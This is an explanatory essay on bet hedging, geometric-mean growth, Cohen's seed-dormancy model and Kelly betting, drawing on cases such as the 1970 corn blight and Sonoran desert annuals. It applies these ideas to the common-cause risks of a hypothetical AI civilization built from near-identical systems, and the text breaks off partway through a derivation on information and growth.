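# Bet hedging, requisite variety and planned reserves: how a uniform AI civilization could survive an unpredictable environment

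## Background: unpredictable environments and a uniform AI civilization

A population perfectly suited to its present conditions can still die out in one bad year. If every member thrives in wet soil and withers in dry soil, a drought kills them all. Many organisms reduce this risk by keeping several types alive at once, though they grow more slowly in ordinary years as a result. Biologists call this strategy bet hedging. It lowers average success but makes success vary less from one generation to the next. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby developed a related idea in the 1950s from the study of control. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different responses a regulator needs to hold an outcome steady. Both ideas are relevant to a hypothetical society run by near-identical AI systems, which would have given up most of the protection that variety provides.

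The American corn crop of 1970 is a well-documented case of a uniform population harmed by a change in its environment. Since the early 1960s, seed companies had been breeding from plants with "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm", a trait carried outside the cell nucleus that spared them the cost of removing tassels by hand. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the 1970 crop had this trait. When breeders introduced it, nobody knew that it also made corn unusually vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. A new race of the blight fungus spread from the Southeast in late winter to Minnesota and Ontario by the end of August. The blight, together with drought in some areas, cut the harvest about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent, below the forecast of 4.8 billion. Some fields were nearly a total loss.

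The country lost only about a sixth of one harvest. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) argues that the trait was a real technical advance and the outcome was unusually bad luck, disputing the textbook version in which careless breeders ignored the dangers of uniformity. That may well be right, but a choice that is sensible by the average of past years can still expose nearly everything to the same shock.

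### Why the average misleads

Populations grow by multiplication, so a population can shrink even when the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of its yearly growth factors is above 1. Suppose a population doubles in good years and keeps only 40 percent of its members in bad ones, with good and bad years alternating. Its growth factors are 2 and 0.4, and their arithmetic mean is 1.2, which would mean growth of 20 percent a year if it applied every year. But starting from 1,000 individuals, the population rises to 2,000 after one year, then falls to 800 after two and 640 after four.

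The right average here is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* growth factors:

$$G = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln x_i\right)$$

The geometric mean of the yearly growth factors 2 and 0.4 is the square root of 0.8, about 0.89, so the population shrinks by around 11 percent a year on average. The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms of those factors, about −0.11 here, and its sign determines whether the population grows or declines.

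Variation reduces a lineage's long-run growth even when its average growth factor stays the same. In *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, the evolutionary biologist Stearns (2000) compared a lineage whose growth factor alternates between 2 and 3 with one that alternates between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but after six generations one founder has 216 descendants in the steadier lineage and 64 in the other. By a common approximation, the geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for variation, equal to the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. The approximation works well for small swings but is less accurate for large ones (for 2 and 0.4 it gives 0.93, which is a little too high).

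Bet hedging gives up some of the arithmetic mean to raise the geometric mean. The table compares three invented types over five good years and five bad years.

| Growth factor in good years | Growth factor in bad years | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 individuals after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 328 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1,217 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

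The cautious type, with factors of 1.3 and 0.8, has the lowest ordinary average but is the only one that grows. The type with the highest average dies out in its first bad year. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* that a single generation of zero fitness makes the geometric mean zero, however many good years follow.

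Real environments do not alternate regularly between good and bad years. Suppose a fair coin decides each year whether the population is multiplied by 2 or by 0.4. The expected population, averaged over all possible sequences of tosses, grows by 20 percent a year, so 1,000 individuals have an expected 83 billion descendants after a century. Yet in the typical sequence, with fifty good years and fifty bad, fewer than one individual remains. A few very lucky sequences account for almost all of the expected population, and only about one sequence in ten ends the century above its starting size. Lewontin and Cohen's *On population growth in a randomly varying environment* (1969) showed more generally that expected population size can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) treats the logarithm of population size as a random walk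 whose drift is the long-run growth rate, and extinction is eventually certain unless that rate is positive.

Stearns traces this reasoning, later used in biology, to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 imagined a Petersburg merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. The merchant should decline the insurance if he goes by the ordinary average. Bernoulli used the geometric mean instead and concluded that the merchant should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and take the risk if it is above. Insurance can therefore be prudent for a merchant with most of his wealth on a single ship, even though it costs more than the expected loss. Bernoulli also advised dividing goods at risk into several portions.

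*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) criticizes models that judge strategies by their long-run results because they assume an infinite time horizon, which neither investors nor species have. Stearns notes that where bad years are rare and variation is otherwise low, risk-prone types can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. A uniform population might therefore look like the better design for a very long time. The objection to judging by the long run matters less the longer the population is supposed to last, and some writers on AI have in mind institutions that would last for millions of years.

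### Three kinds of unpredictability

The merchant knew what could happen to his ship and how often it happened. When the possible states of an environment and their odds are known, chance still decides each year's outcome, but anyone can calculate each strategy's long-run growth rate in advance and choose the best. Most textbook examples of bet hedging involve environments of this kind.

In other, nonstationary environments, the states are familiar but their odds change. The checkerspot butterflies of the San Francisco Bay Area live in scattered local populations. After the drought of the 1970s, emigrants from the largest population, at Morgan Hill, helped resettle emptied sites. That population still had several hundred thousand butterflies in 1989, but it died out in 1998. Macmillan's *Knowledge of metapopulation dynamics helps us conserve species* reports that the ecologist Paul Ehrlich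 and his colleagues examined seventy years of climate data and blamed increasing variation in the climate. The butterflies had lived with variable weather before, but it now varied more, and a strategy that suited the old conditions no longer suited the new ones. This may be a growing problem. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, a study of annual killifish, observes that climate change alters the predictability of conditions as well as the conditions themselves.

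The corn blight belongs to a third kind of unpredictability, in which nobody has listed the state that matters. Plant breeders knew the disease, but they did not know of a race of the fungus that was especially destructive to corn with one type of cytoplasm. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes the vast planting of that corn as the perfect host for a previously unknown race. Breeders could easily have listed "some new disease" as a possibility, but a seed company could not have used an entry that vague to decide which corn to keep.

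An unlisted state can also overturn a calculation that is otherwise correct. Suppose a population grows by a steady 5 percent a year, but a disaster that leaves only one member in a thousand alive strikes once a century on average. The disaster lowers the long-run growth rate from about +0.05 to about −0.02, which puts the population on course for extinction. Even ninety-nine years of good records could fail to include such a disaster.

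### Standing diversity, planned reserves and plasticity

Standing diversity means having different types alive and in use at the same time, before anyone knows which will be needed. A gardener who sows an early bean and a late one in the same spring has it. In most years one bean does worse than the other, so the gardener harvests less than if they had planted only the better one. But they don't have to forecast the weather or decide what to do when it changes.

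A planned reserve is an alternative or a stock that its owner keeps out of use until they recognize a need for it, such as the spare wheel in a car. The spare costs little to carry, but the driver has to notice the puncture, stop and fit the wheel, and the spare is useless if it has gone flat without anyone noticing.

Plasticity is the ability of one individual or design to change its response after reading a cue, a signal that carries some information about the environment. Someone who sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella is plastic in this sense. Some zooplankton, tiny drifting animals, grow protective armour when predators threaten. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* cites them in arguing that plasticity should be the main response where change is fairly rapid but predictable. However, *Aberrant clones*, a study of duckweed, notes that adaptive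 plasticity can evolve only as far as dependable cues are available. A person who has never seen rain doesn't know what dark clouds mean, so having an umbrella at home doesn't help them.

Real cases mix these arrangements. Desert plants that leave part of their seed dormant in the soil, the classic example in biology, keep a stock as a reserve does, but nobody decides when to draw on it. Populations can also adjust through natural selection, which biologists call adaptive tracking. The types that suit new conditions leave more offspring and become more common. Maloney and colleagues stress that tracking takes several generations and can lag behind a fast-changing environment. It also needs heritable differences, so a population without any cannot track at all.

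The recovery from the corn blight used an existing alternative, corn with ordinary cytoplasm, which resisted the new fungus. In 1971 growers outside the deep South planted 5 to 20 percent more of it than expected. They were also lucky with the weather, which was cool and dry from mid-July to mid-August. Bauer considered this the largest single reason that the disease did less harm that year. Jerald Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, emphasizes the speed of the research. By late summer of 1970 pathologists had identified the cause and a possible solution, and two years later the solution was in place and average yields were 10 percent above any earlier level. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on reserves, but the fungus could not infect the people working on the recovery, and most of the crop had survived to feed the country while they worked.

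### A uniform AI civilization

A uniform AI civilization is a hypothetical society in which AI systems do most of the governing, research, production and defence. All of them are copies of one or a few designs and share the same goals, and they check one another so that no copy drifts away from those goals as it learns. Parts of this arrangement already appear in proposals. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how people might use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce a constitution. AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. People would store copies of the system's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, in several locations, and could reload the original to check whether later systems still held to their first goals.

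Storing the weights in several places protects against a fire at one of them, but not against a flaw in the weights, since every copy has it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once because they share a weakness or meet the same shock. Corn plants in Florida and Illinois were also copies spread over many places. A committee of the US National Academies later raised the same concern on a larger scale, because the products of a few major breeding programs now cover entire continents.

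"Uniform" can refer to goals, to design or to hardware. AI systems with different designs could pursue the same goal, copies of a single design could receive different goals, and either could run on one make of chip or on several. If the shared goal is mistaken, a variety of designs may only help the civilization to pursue it more reliably. A shared design leaves every copy open to the same misleading input, and shared hardware exposes every system that runs on it to the same manufacturing fault. Uniformity in one respect can be enough for a disaster, as it was in the blight, because breeders had put the same cytoplasm into many otherwise different hybrids.

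A common design also does not guarantee common behaviour. Maloney and colleagues tracked 252 fruit flies, each alone in a circular arena, for up to 30 days. Individual flies differed in their preference for turning left or right, and the preferences shifted over time. In further tests on genetically near-identical flies from several inbred lines, the amount of variation differed from line to line. One genotype can therefore produce a range of behaviour. That range may not protect against a weakness in the shared design, because every fly in a line still carries nearly the same genes.

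A civilization might accept uniformity for good reasons. Copies with the same goals have less cause to fight, and a proven design takes fewer resources to reproduce than a dozen experimental ones. The civilization could also store other designs, energy and materials for use when something went wrong. The questions are what it would lose by being uniform in an environment that nobody can fully predict, and whether planned reserves could make up for that loss.

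## How bet hedging works in living things

The biological theory of bet hedging began with seeds. An annual plant lives for a single season, and in a desert, too little rain can kill every seedling before it reproduces. Many desert annuals persist because only some of their seeds germinate each year. The others lie dormant in the soil, where some die, so a plant with dormant seeds has fewer offspring in a good year than a plant whose seeds all sprout. In 1966, Cohen used a short mathematical model to show that a lineage can still grow faster in the long run by leaving some seeds dormant.

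Other biologists generalized the argument. In 1974 Slatkin described genotypes (sets of inherited genes) that hedge their bets, and biologists kept the term. Yasui (2022), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered*, traces how the definition changed. Slatkin concluded that when gene variants produce the same mean number of offspring, the one with the smaller variance in that number would spread. In 1987 Seger and Brockmann added that a hedger gives up some of its expected success to make its success vary less. Most later definitions mention this trade-off, though biologists still disagree about whether it is essential.

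### One safe type or several types at once

Seger and Brockmann illustrated the idea with an imaginary annual plant, and Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) work through the example in detail in *Bet-hedging*. Each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and the whole population gets the same weather. No plant can adjust its development to that year's weather. The table gives the relative seed output of four genotypes, where 1 might stand for 100 seeds.

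| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest ordinary average and the generalist has the lowest, but the generalist would still displace both specialists in time because it has the highest geometric mean. It never has a very good year or a bad one. Biologists call this strategy, in which every individual belongs to one safe type, conservative bet hedging.

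The mixed genotype does better still. Each of its seeds has a 44 percent chance of growing into a dry-year plant and a 56 percent chance of growing into a wet-year plant, whatever the weather. This is diversified bet hedging, in which one genotype produces several types. Its average output is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.6, or 0.776, in a dry year, and the same calculation for a wet year gives 0.815. The mixed genotype's ordinary average across the two kinds of year is about half a percent lower than the wet-year specialist's. Yet over a century with fifty wet years and fifty dry ones, its numbers relative to the specialist's would grow about fourteenfold.

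Birds that lay small clutches may be conservative hedgers. A large clutch pays off when food is plentiful but can fail badly when it is scarce. In 1987 Boyce and Perrins reported clutches that were smaller than the size with the highest arithmetic mean result, but consistent with the best long-run result over variable years. In *How Animals Play the Odds*, profmcinerney writes that bet hedging in birds is contested and that other biologists have heavily criticized the work. Plants with dormant seeds are the standard example of diversified hedging, since some of each plant's offspring grow now and others grow later. *Empirical Evidence of a Bet-Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode* argues that a parasitic worm uses a similar strategy.

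A parent can produce a mixture by making a fixed proportion of each type or by assigning each offspring's type at random, which biologists call adaptive coin flipping. The two methods give nearly the same mixture among thousands of offspring, but chance matters in a small brood. If each of four offspring has an even chance of being either type, all four will be the same type one time in eight.

Fruit flies may hedge their bets through random variation in how strongly they prefer light. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* compares strains from Finland and Kenya. The strains differ in how variable their preferences are, and the difference persists in the laboratory, which suggests a genetic basis. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya, so varied preferences might be useful there, although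 nobody has yet shown that they help the flies leave more descendants. Some bacteria also switch at random between growing and dormant states.

Conservative and diversified hedging reduce risk by different routes, which Starrfelt and Kokko separate with a formula. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance in one individual's success, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the successes of two individuals of the same genotype living in the same year. In a large population, the variance of the genotype's average success is

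$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \rho\,\sigma^2$$

All wet-year specialists do well or badly together, so their correlation is 1, and the variance is 0.04 both for each plant and for the whole genotype. The generalist cuts the individual variance to zero. The mixed genotype leaves individual variance almost unchanged, at about 0.042, because each plant is still a specialist that may meet the wrong weather. But a year that is bad for some of its plants is good for the others, so the correlation drops to about 0.01 and the variance for the whole genotype drops to about 0.0004.

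Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two kinds of hedging as ends of a continuum, since an organism could reduce individual variance and the correlation between individuals at the same time. Their formula also implies that having more individuals gives no protection by itself. In a dry year, a million perfectly correlated plants lose the same share of their output as ten. Engineers have the same problem when several units fail from a common cause.

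Where correlation is already low, hedging may bring almost no benefit. Suppose a mother lays two eggs and each nest has an even chance of flooding, independently of the others. If she puts both eggs in one nest, either both young survive or neither does. If she uses two nests, she has a one-in-four chance of no survivors, a one-in-four chance of two and an even chance of one. The average is one survivor either way, and the successes and failures of many mothers even out within each generation whether or not they spread their eggs. Starrfelt and Kokko conclude that even a very small disadvantage to using a second nest could make it a bad choice. If floods hit every nest in the same year, a second nest nearby would not help either.

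### Cohen's model of seed dormancy

Cohen's model shows how much seed a plant should leave in the ground. Each year is good with probability $p$ and bad otherwise, and the plant cannot tell which is coming. A fraction $g$ of the seeds germinates. Each germinated seed yields $Y$ new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability $s$. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* uses the same set-up, with all germinated plants dying at the end of the year whatever their yield.

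The number of seeds therefore changes by one of two factors:

$$\lambda_{\text{good}} = gY + (1-g)s, \qquad \lambda_{\text{bad}} = (1-g)s$$

The arithmetic mean of these factors is $g\,pY + (1-g)s$. Its graph against $g$ is a straight line, so the highest value is at one end. A plant that maximized this mean would germinate all its seeds if the expected yield $pY$ were greater than $s$, and none if it were smaller.

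The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the two factors:

$$r(g) = p\ln\big(gY + (1-g)s\big) + (1-p)\ln\big((1-g)s\big)$$

This curve can have its peak in the middle. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p(Y-s)}{gY+(1-g)s} = \frac{1-p}{1-g}$$

On the left is the gain in a good year from germinating slightly more seed, weighted by how often good years come. On the right is the corresponding loss in a bad year. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $g$ gives the best fraction:

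$$g^* = \frac{pY - s}{Y - s}$$

The formula applies when $pY$ is greater than $s$. If $pY$ is smaller, the best choice is to leave every seed dormant, but the population still shrinks as seeds die in the soil.

Suppose that four years in five are good ($p = 0.8$), that a germinated seed yields five new ones in a good year ($Y = 5$), and that 90 percent of dormant seeds survive each year ($s = 0.9$). The best fraction is then 3.1 divided by 4.1, or about 0.76. The table compares it with some alternatives.

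| Fraction germinating | Factor in good years | Factor in bad years | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.96 | 0.009 | 3.97 | 1.40 |
| 0.90 | 4.59 | 0.09 | 3.69 | 2.09 |
| 0.76 | 4.00 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.50 | 2.95 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Holding back about a quarter of the seed lowers the arithmetic mean by 19 percent, from 4.0 to about 3.24, but raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 2.24. Without dormancy, the population has an 11 percent chance of surviving ten years, because all ten must be good.

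The first few dormant seeds matter most. Keeping just 1 percent dormant lowers the arithmetic mean by less than 1 percent, and it turns certain extinction into growth of about 40 percent a year. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, and germinating any fraction between a half and nine-tenths of the seeds gives a geometric mean above 2. A lineage therefore doesn't need to get the fraction exactly right, as long as it doesn't germinate everything. This depends on the population being large, because a 1 percent dormancy rate leaves about 10,000 dormant seeds out of a million but often none out of fifty.

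The dormant share can also be written as

$$1 - g^* = (1-p)\,\frac{Y}{Y-s}$$

With yield and survival fixed, this share is proportional to the frequency of bad years, so if bad years in the example become twice as common, the dormant share doubles from 24 to 49 percent. Better survival in the soil also raises the share, because fewer seeds die while waiting, and a higher yield lowers it. When the yield is very large, the germinating fraction approaches the probability of a good year, as in proportional betting, where a gambler divides a stake according to the probability of each outcome.

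Even the best fraction offers limited protection against a run of bad years. In the example, 1,000 seeds fall to about 220 after one bad year, 48 after two and 11 after three. The formula assumes that each year has an independent one-in-five chance of being bad, which would make three bad years in a row rare. It also ignores crowding among seedlings and any cue that might help a seed germinate at the right time.

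A population can also lose dormancy during a run of good years. In each good year of the example, a mutant whose seeds all germinate multiplies by 5, while the hedging plants multiply by 4. After ten straight good years, the ratio of mutants to hedgers would be about nine times what it was at the start. The next bad year would kill all the mutants, and if they had already replaced the hedgers, the whole population would die out. *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) studies this weakness of strategies that are harmful at first and beneficial only much later. Designers of an artificial population could in principle maintain its protection through a long good spell, though they too would see a loss every year and no benefit until something went wrong.

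### A test with a fungus

*Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa* (Graham, Smith and Simons, 2014) tested Cohen's prediction by letting dormancy evolve in the laboratory. *Neurospora crassa* is a mould that produces spores, some of which stay dormant as seeds do. The experiment used 12 genetic lineages that began with different fractions of dormant spores. A heat treatment that only dormant spores could survive served as a bad year.

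In the dataset that Graham, Smith and Simons published in 2014, bad years arrived unpredictably and at different frequencies in five groups. These differences help to separate two theories of what natural selection favours. According to the dataset's description, if selection maximizes the geometric mean, dormancy should evolve in proportion to the frequency of bad years. If it maximizes the arithmetic mean, dormancy should disappear wherever bad years make up less than half of the total. The predictions therefore conflict wherever bad years occur but are in the minority.

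Across 88 independently evolving samples, the final fraction of dormant spores was proportional to the frequency of bad years. The fraction had risen in some samples and fallen in others, depending on where they started. If it had only risen, the heat treatment might have selected for tougher spores, or something else about laboratory life might have favoured dormancy in every group. Neither possibility explains nearly as well why dormancy moved in both directions, towards levels that depended on the frequency of bad years.

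The result supports Cohen's theory under the conditions the theory assumes. The experimenters kept the odds of disaster constant for each group, so the lineages had time to adapt to a particular frequency. The lineages also had heritable differences in dormancy for selection to act on. The experiment doesn't show that a lineage adapted to one frequency of bad years would cope if bad years suddenly came twice as often, or if the danger were something other than heat.

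### Dormant seeds in the Sonoran Desert

Because field biologists cannot control how often bad years occur, they compare species that respond differently to the same weather. On Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, researchers have spent decades following winter annuals, which are plants that grow during the cool season. Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarizes 21 years of the data. Reproduction varies from year to year mainly with rainfall during the growing season, and some species are more sensitive to it than others. Theory predicts that a smaller fraction of the sensitive species' seeds will germinate, because these species reproduce much less in dry years, and the data match this prediction.

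Cohen's model also predicts more dormancy where buried seeds survive well. In 2014 Gremer and Venable tested both predictions on the Sonoran plants, and accurately predicted lower germination for species whose seeds seldom died and whose seedlings' success varied widely. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, extended the work to germination within a season as well as between years. They built models of 12 species from long-term records of survival and reproduction, calculated the best germination fractions, and compared them with the fractions in the field. The comparison had to allow for predictive germination, in which seeds respond to conditions that tend to precede good growth, because a seed may stay dormant either as part of a hedge or because it hasn't received the right cue.

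*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* measures how well three traits explain the differences in germination between species. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population follows it. The traits are the survival of dormant seeds, how steeply seed yield rises with rainfall, and a baseline level of yield. Together they explained 90 percent of the variance in the germination fractions that the model predicted and 69 percent of the variance in the fractions that researchers observed. Seed survival had the largest negative effect in both cases, as expected from Cohen's formula.

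The model predicts the pattern across species better than it predicts the fraction of seeds each one germinates. Converted from a logit scale to ordinary fractions, the analysis's equations for predicted and observed germination imply that a species with average traits should germinate about 71 percent of its seeds but germinates about 43 percent. The plants therefore hold back roughly twice as much seed as the model predicts. A model can rank species well by the risks they face but poorly estimate how much protection each one has.

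Another winter annual fits the theory less well. Ecologists monitored 20 of its populations for 15 years and ran three years of germination experiments. Delayed germination increased long-run growth in only 7 of the populations, and it did not consistently trade a lower arithmetic mean for a higher geometric mean, as the theory predicts. The best germination fractions were 2 to 5 times higher than the observed ones, and populations that faced greater risks did not hold back more seed. Perhaps the model omitted a danger that makes waiting worthwhile, or dormancy in this plant has some other function. A seed bank by itself is therefore not evidence of bet hedging.

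### Why proof is rare

A trait that varies between individuals is easy to find, and it is tempting to call the variation a hedge. Simons proposed a stricter standard in a 2011 review. The study of fruit flies and light sets out his six categories of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. a description of a trait that could be a hedge;
2. a measurement of how much the relevant part of the environment varies;
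3. a genetic mechanism for the variation, or differences in variability between genotypes;
4. evidence that the different types differ in survival or reproduction;
5. an experiment showing that hedging raises the geometric mean in a fluctuating environment;
6. a match between the amount of variation observed and the amount that theory predicts.

The fly study claims the first three. It suggests ways light preference might affect reproduction but doesn't establish them. Simons reviewed 103 studies, and according to Yasui only 12 gave strong evidence based on the geometric mean. The fungus experiment came three years later and arguably reaches the top two categories, but in a laboratory rather than in nature.

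Under the usual definition, a researcher has to show that a supposed hedger has a lower arithmetic mean and a higher geometric mean than a type that doesn't hedge. The geometric mean depends heavily on the worst years, which may not occur during the study. If a disaster strikes once in fifty years on average, a thirty-year study has a 55 percent chance of seeing none, and the hedger would then look inferior. When a bad year does come, its effect on the geometric mean depends on exactly how many individuals survive. Factors of 0.02 and 0.002 can both look like near-total failure in the field, but their logarithms, which determine the geometric mean, differ greatly.

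Testing for bet hedging also requires comparing the hedger with a similar organism that doesn't hedge. An otherwise identical plant whose seeds all germinate at once may not exist, especially if bad years have already eliminated such plants. Comparing the hedger with a different species or population introduces other differences that might explain the result. The comparison is easier in microbes, because researchers can grow genetically identical cells and watch them diverge. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists what a convincing demonstration in microbes requires. The different cell types must arise without genetic differences, and cells must be able to switch between them in both directions. The environment must also change so unpredictably that sensing the change and responding to it would do the cells more harm than good.

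Evidence from laboratory microbes has its own weakness, because their natural environments are hard to study. *Courting disaster* warns that biologists have described the cellular machinery of random switching in great detail, but widely assume that it evolved as a hedge without evidence that it raises the geometric mean in nature. A mixture of cell types could also be a side effect of imprecise chemistry. Mathematics can show when variety would be a net benefit, but for most proposed cases biologists haven't established whether the organism evolved variety for that reason.

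### Does a hedge have to cost something?

Some biologists think the shortage of proof comes partly from the definition. Yasui argues that reviewers ask too much when they require every hedger to have a visibly lower arithmetic mean. In his example, genotype A has average success of 10, 15 and 1 over three generations, while genotype B has 9, 9 and 7. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 8.67 against 8.33, and B has the higher geometric mean, 8.28 against 5.31, so B counts as a bet hedger under the usual definition. If B's success in the third generation were 9 instead of 7, its arithmetic mean would rise to 9, above A's, and B would no longer qualify even though its success would be steadier.

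Yasui argues that the disadvantage of hedging belongs to the genotype and may not show in the individuals a researcher measures. For example, a hedger in good conditions may outperform a non-hedger in poor ones. In his experiment with field crickets, females that mated with several males had higher average success in some generations than females that mated with one, and a higher geometric mean overall. He proposes calling any strategy bet hedging if it raises the geometric mean across generations and so helps its genotype avoid extinction in an unpredictable environment. This definition would make hedging what he calls "a universal law of biology".

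Starrfelt and Kokko had already given a reason to keep the cost in the definition. In the frogs they discuss, females that spawned with several males in different nests had more offspring on average. Natural selection will favour a strategy that raises the ordinary average even in a world without bad years, so bet hedging isn't needed to explain it. Seed dormancy does need a special explanation, because it looks wasteful by the ordinary average. Yasui is right that an individual measurement can miss a real cost, but that is a reason to look harder for the cost. A definition without it would count almost any improvement that also works in bad years as hedging.

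Another difficulty with Yasui's definition is that a higher geometric mean doesn't always improve the chance of survival. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* finds that survival also depends on the variance of the logarithmic growth rate. It also cites work by Weissman and colleagues on the chance that one type will completely replace another. In populations of around 100, the type with the lower geometric mean can have the higher chance when the two means differ by about 0.01. A small population can die out in a short run of bad luck before its long-run advantage has any effect.

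*The foundations of bet hedging* (2024), a philosophical reply to Yasui in *Biology and Philosophy*, finds problems in both the orthodox definition and his more liberal one, and proposes a richer classification of evolutionary responses to unpredictable variation. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction behind it has practical consequences. A change that both improves average performance and reduces risk is worth making anyway. The hard decisions concern protection that lowers performance in every ordinary year, and for these it helps to keep the older, stricter meaning of bet hedging.

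### Insurance within a lifetime

An organism can also play safe for reasons unrelated to the geometric mean. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, give the example of a small bird in winter. It must store enough fat during the day to stay warm at night, but extra fat makes it slower to escape from predators. Starving is worse than being slightly too heavy, so when temperatures or food supplies become more variable, the bird should carry more fat than it needs on a typical night. This maximizes its own expected survival. Haaland and colleagues call this insurance, and it differs from bet hedging because it raises the arithmetic mean.

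The same behaviour can include both insurance and conservative bet hedging. Suppose a bird that breeds slightly late raises weaker young, but one that breeds too early misses the peak in food and loses its whole brood. Some delay makes sense as insurance, because dates and conditions vary among individuals within a year. Further delay would lower the expected number of young but might still benefit the lineage by preventing occasional years in which nearly all its members breed too early. Only this further delay is conservative bet hedging. To separate the two, Haaland and colleagues find the trait values that give the highest arithmetic mean and the highest geometric mean, and count the difference between them as the hedge.

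One model of bet hedging uses a lopsided curve, in which success falls steeply on one side of the best trait value and gently on the other. The more individuals vary around their average, the further that average should move towards the gentle side, as insurance against individuals landing on the steep side. For a curve of width 1, the best shift is 0.044 when individuals vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.458 when the standard deviation is 2. When the curve moves from generation to generation, conservative hedging adds a further shift in the same direction. This extra shift shrinks as diversified hedging spreads individuals over more trait values, so one kind of protection can partly replace the other.

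Diversity itself is worth having only if the environment varies enough. Take a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve of width $\omega$, whose best trait value moves from generation to generation with variance $\tau^2$. Let $V$ be the variance of the trait among the offspring of one genotype. If the average offspring matches the average environment, the long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

$$r(V) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\omega^2 + V) - \frac{\tau^2}{2(\omega^2 + V)}$$

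The first term is how much growth falls because some offspring miss the target, and the second is how much it falls because the target moves. Growth is highest at $V^* = \tau^2 - \omega^2$ if that is positive, and otherwise at zero variance. Haaland and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that found the same threshold. Below it, natural selection favours development that keeps every individual close to a single value.

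Suppose a plant's success falls off with a width of 2 degrees around its best temperature. If the best temperature moves with a standard deviation of 1 degree, all the offspring should be alike, because each can already tolerate most of the change. If it moves with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the offspring should vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees.

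## How much diversity pays, and how far information replaces it

The value of keeping several types alive depends on how unpredictable the environment is and how badly an unsuited type does in it. A formula from gambling theory quantifies both.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. If the results are always correct, he should bet everything each time, and his capital doubles with every game. If one result in ten is wrong, betting everything still gives the highest expected capital, 357 times the original stake after ten games, but the gambler has a 65 percent chance of being broke by then. Kelly showed that his capital grows fastest in the long run if he bets 80 percent of it each time. A win then multiplies it by 1.8 and a loss by 0.2,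 so it grows on average by about 44 percent a game.

Kelly measured growth in bits, using logarithms to base 2 instead of natural logarithms. A doubling each game is growth of 1 bit per game, and growth of 44 percent is about 0.53 bits. This growth rate exactly equals the rate at which the faulty wire transmits information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined it for quite different purposes.

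The result depends on reinvestment. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put each dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Populations grow by multiplication, so they are like the first gambler, who reinvests his winnings.

### Growth when only the suited type survives

Suppose a population has one type for each possible state of the environment, and an individual survives only if its type suits the current state. State $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$. Suited individuals then leave $w_i$ offspring each, and they make up a share $x_i$ of the population. Everyone else dies, so state $i$ multiplies the population by $w_i x_i$, and the long-run growth rate is

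$$r = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (w_i x_i)$$

This rate is the average logarithm of the yield minus two losses, both of which have names in information theory. That average is how fast the population would grow if every individual always suited its environment.

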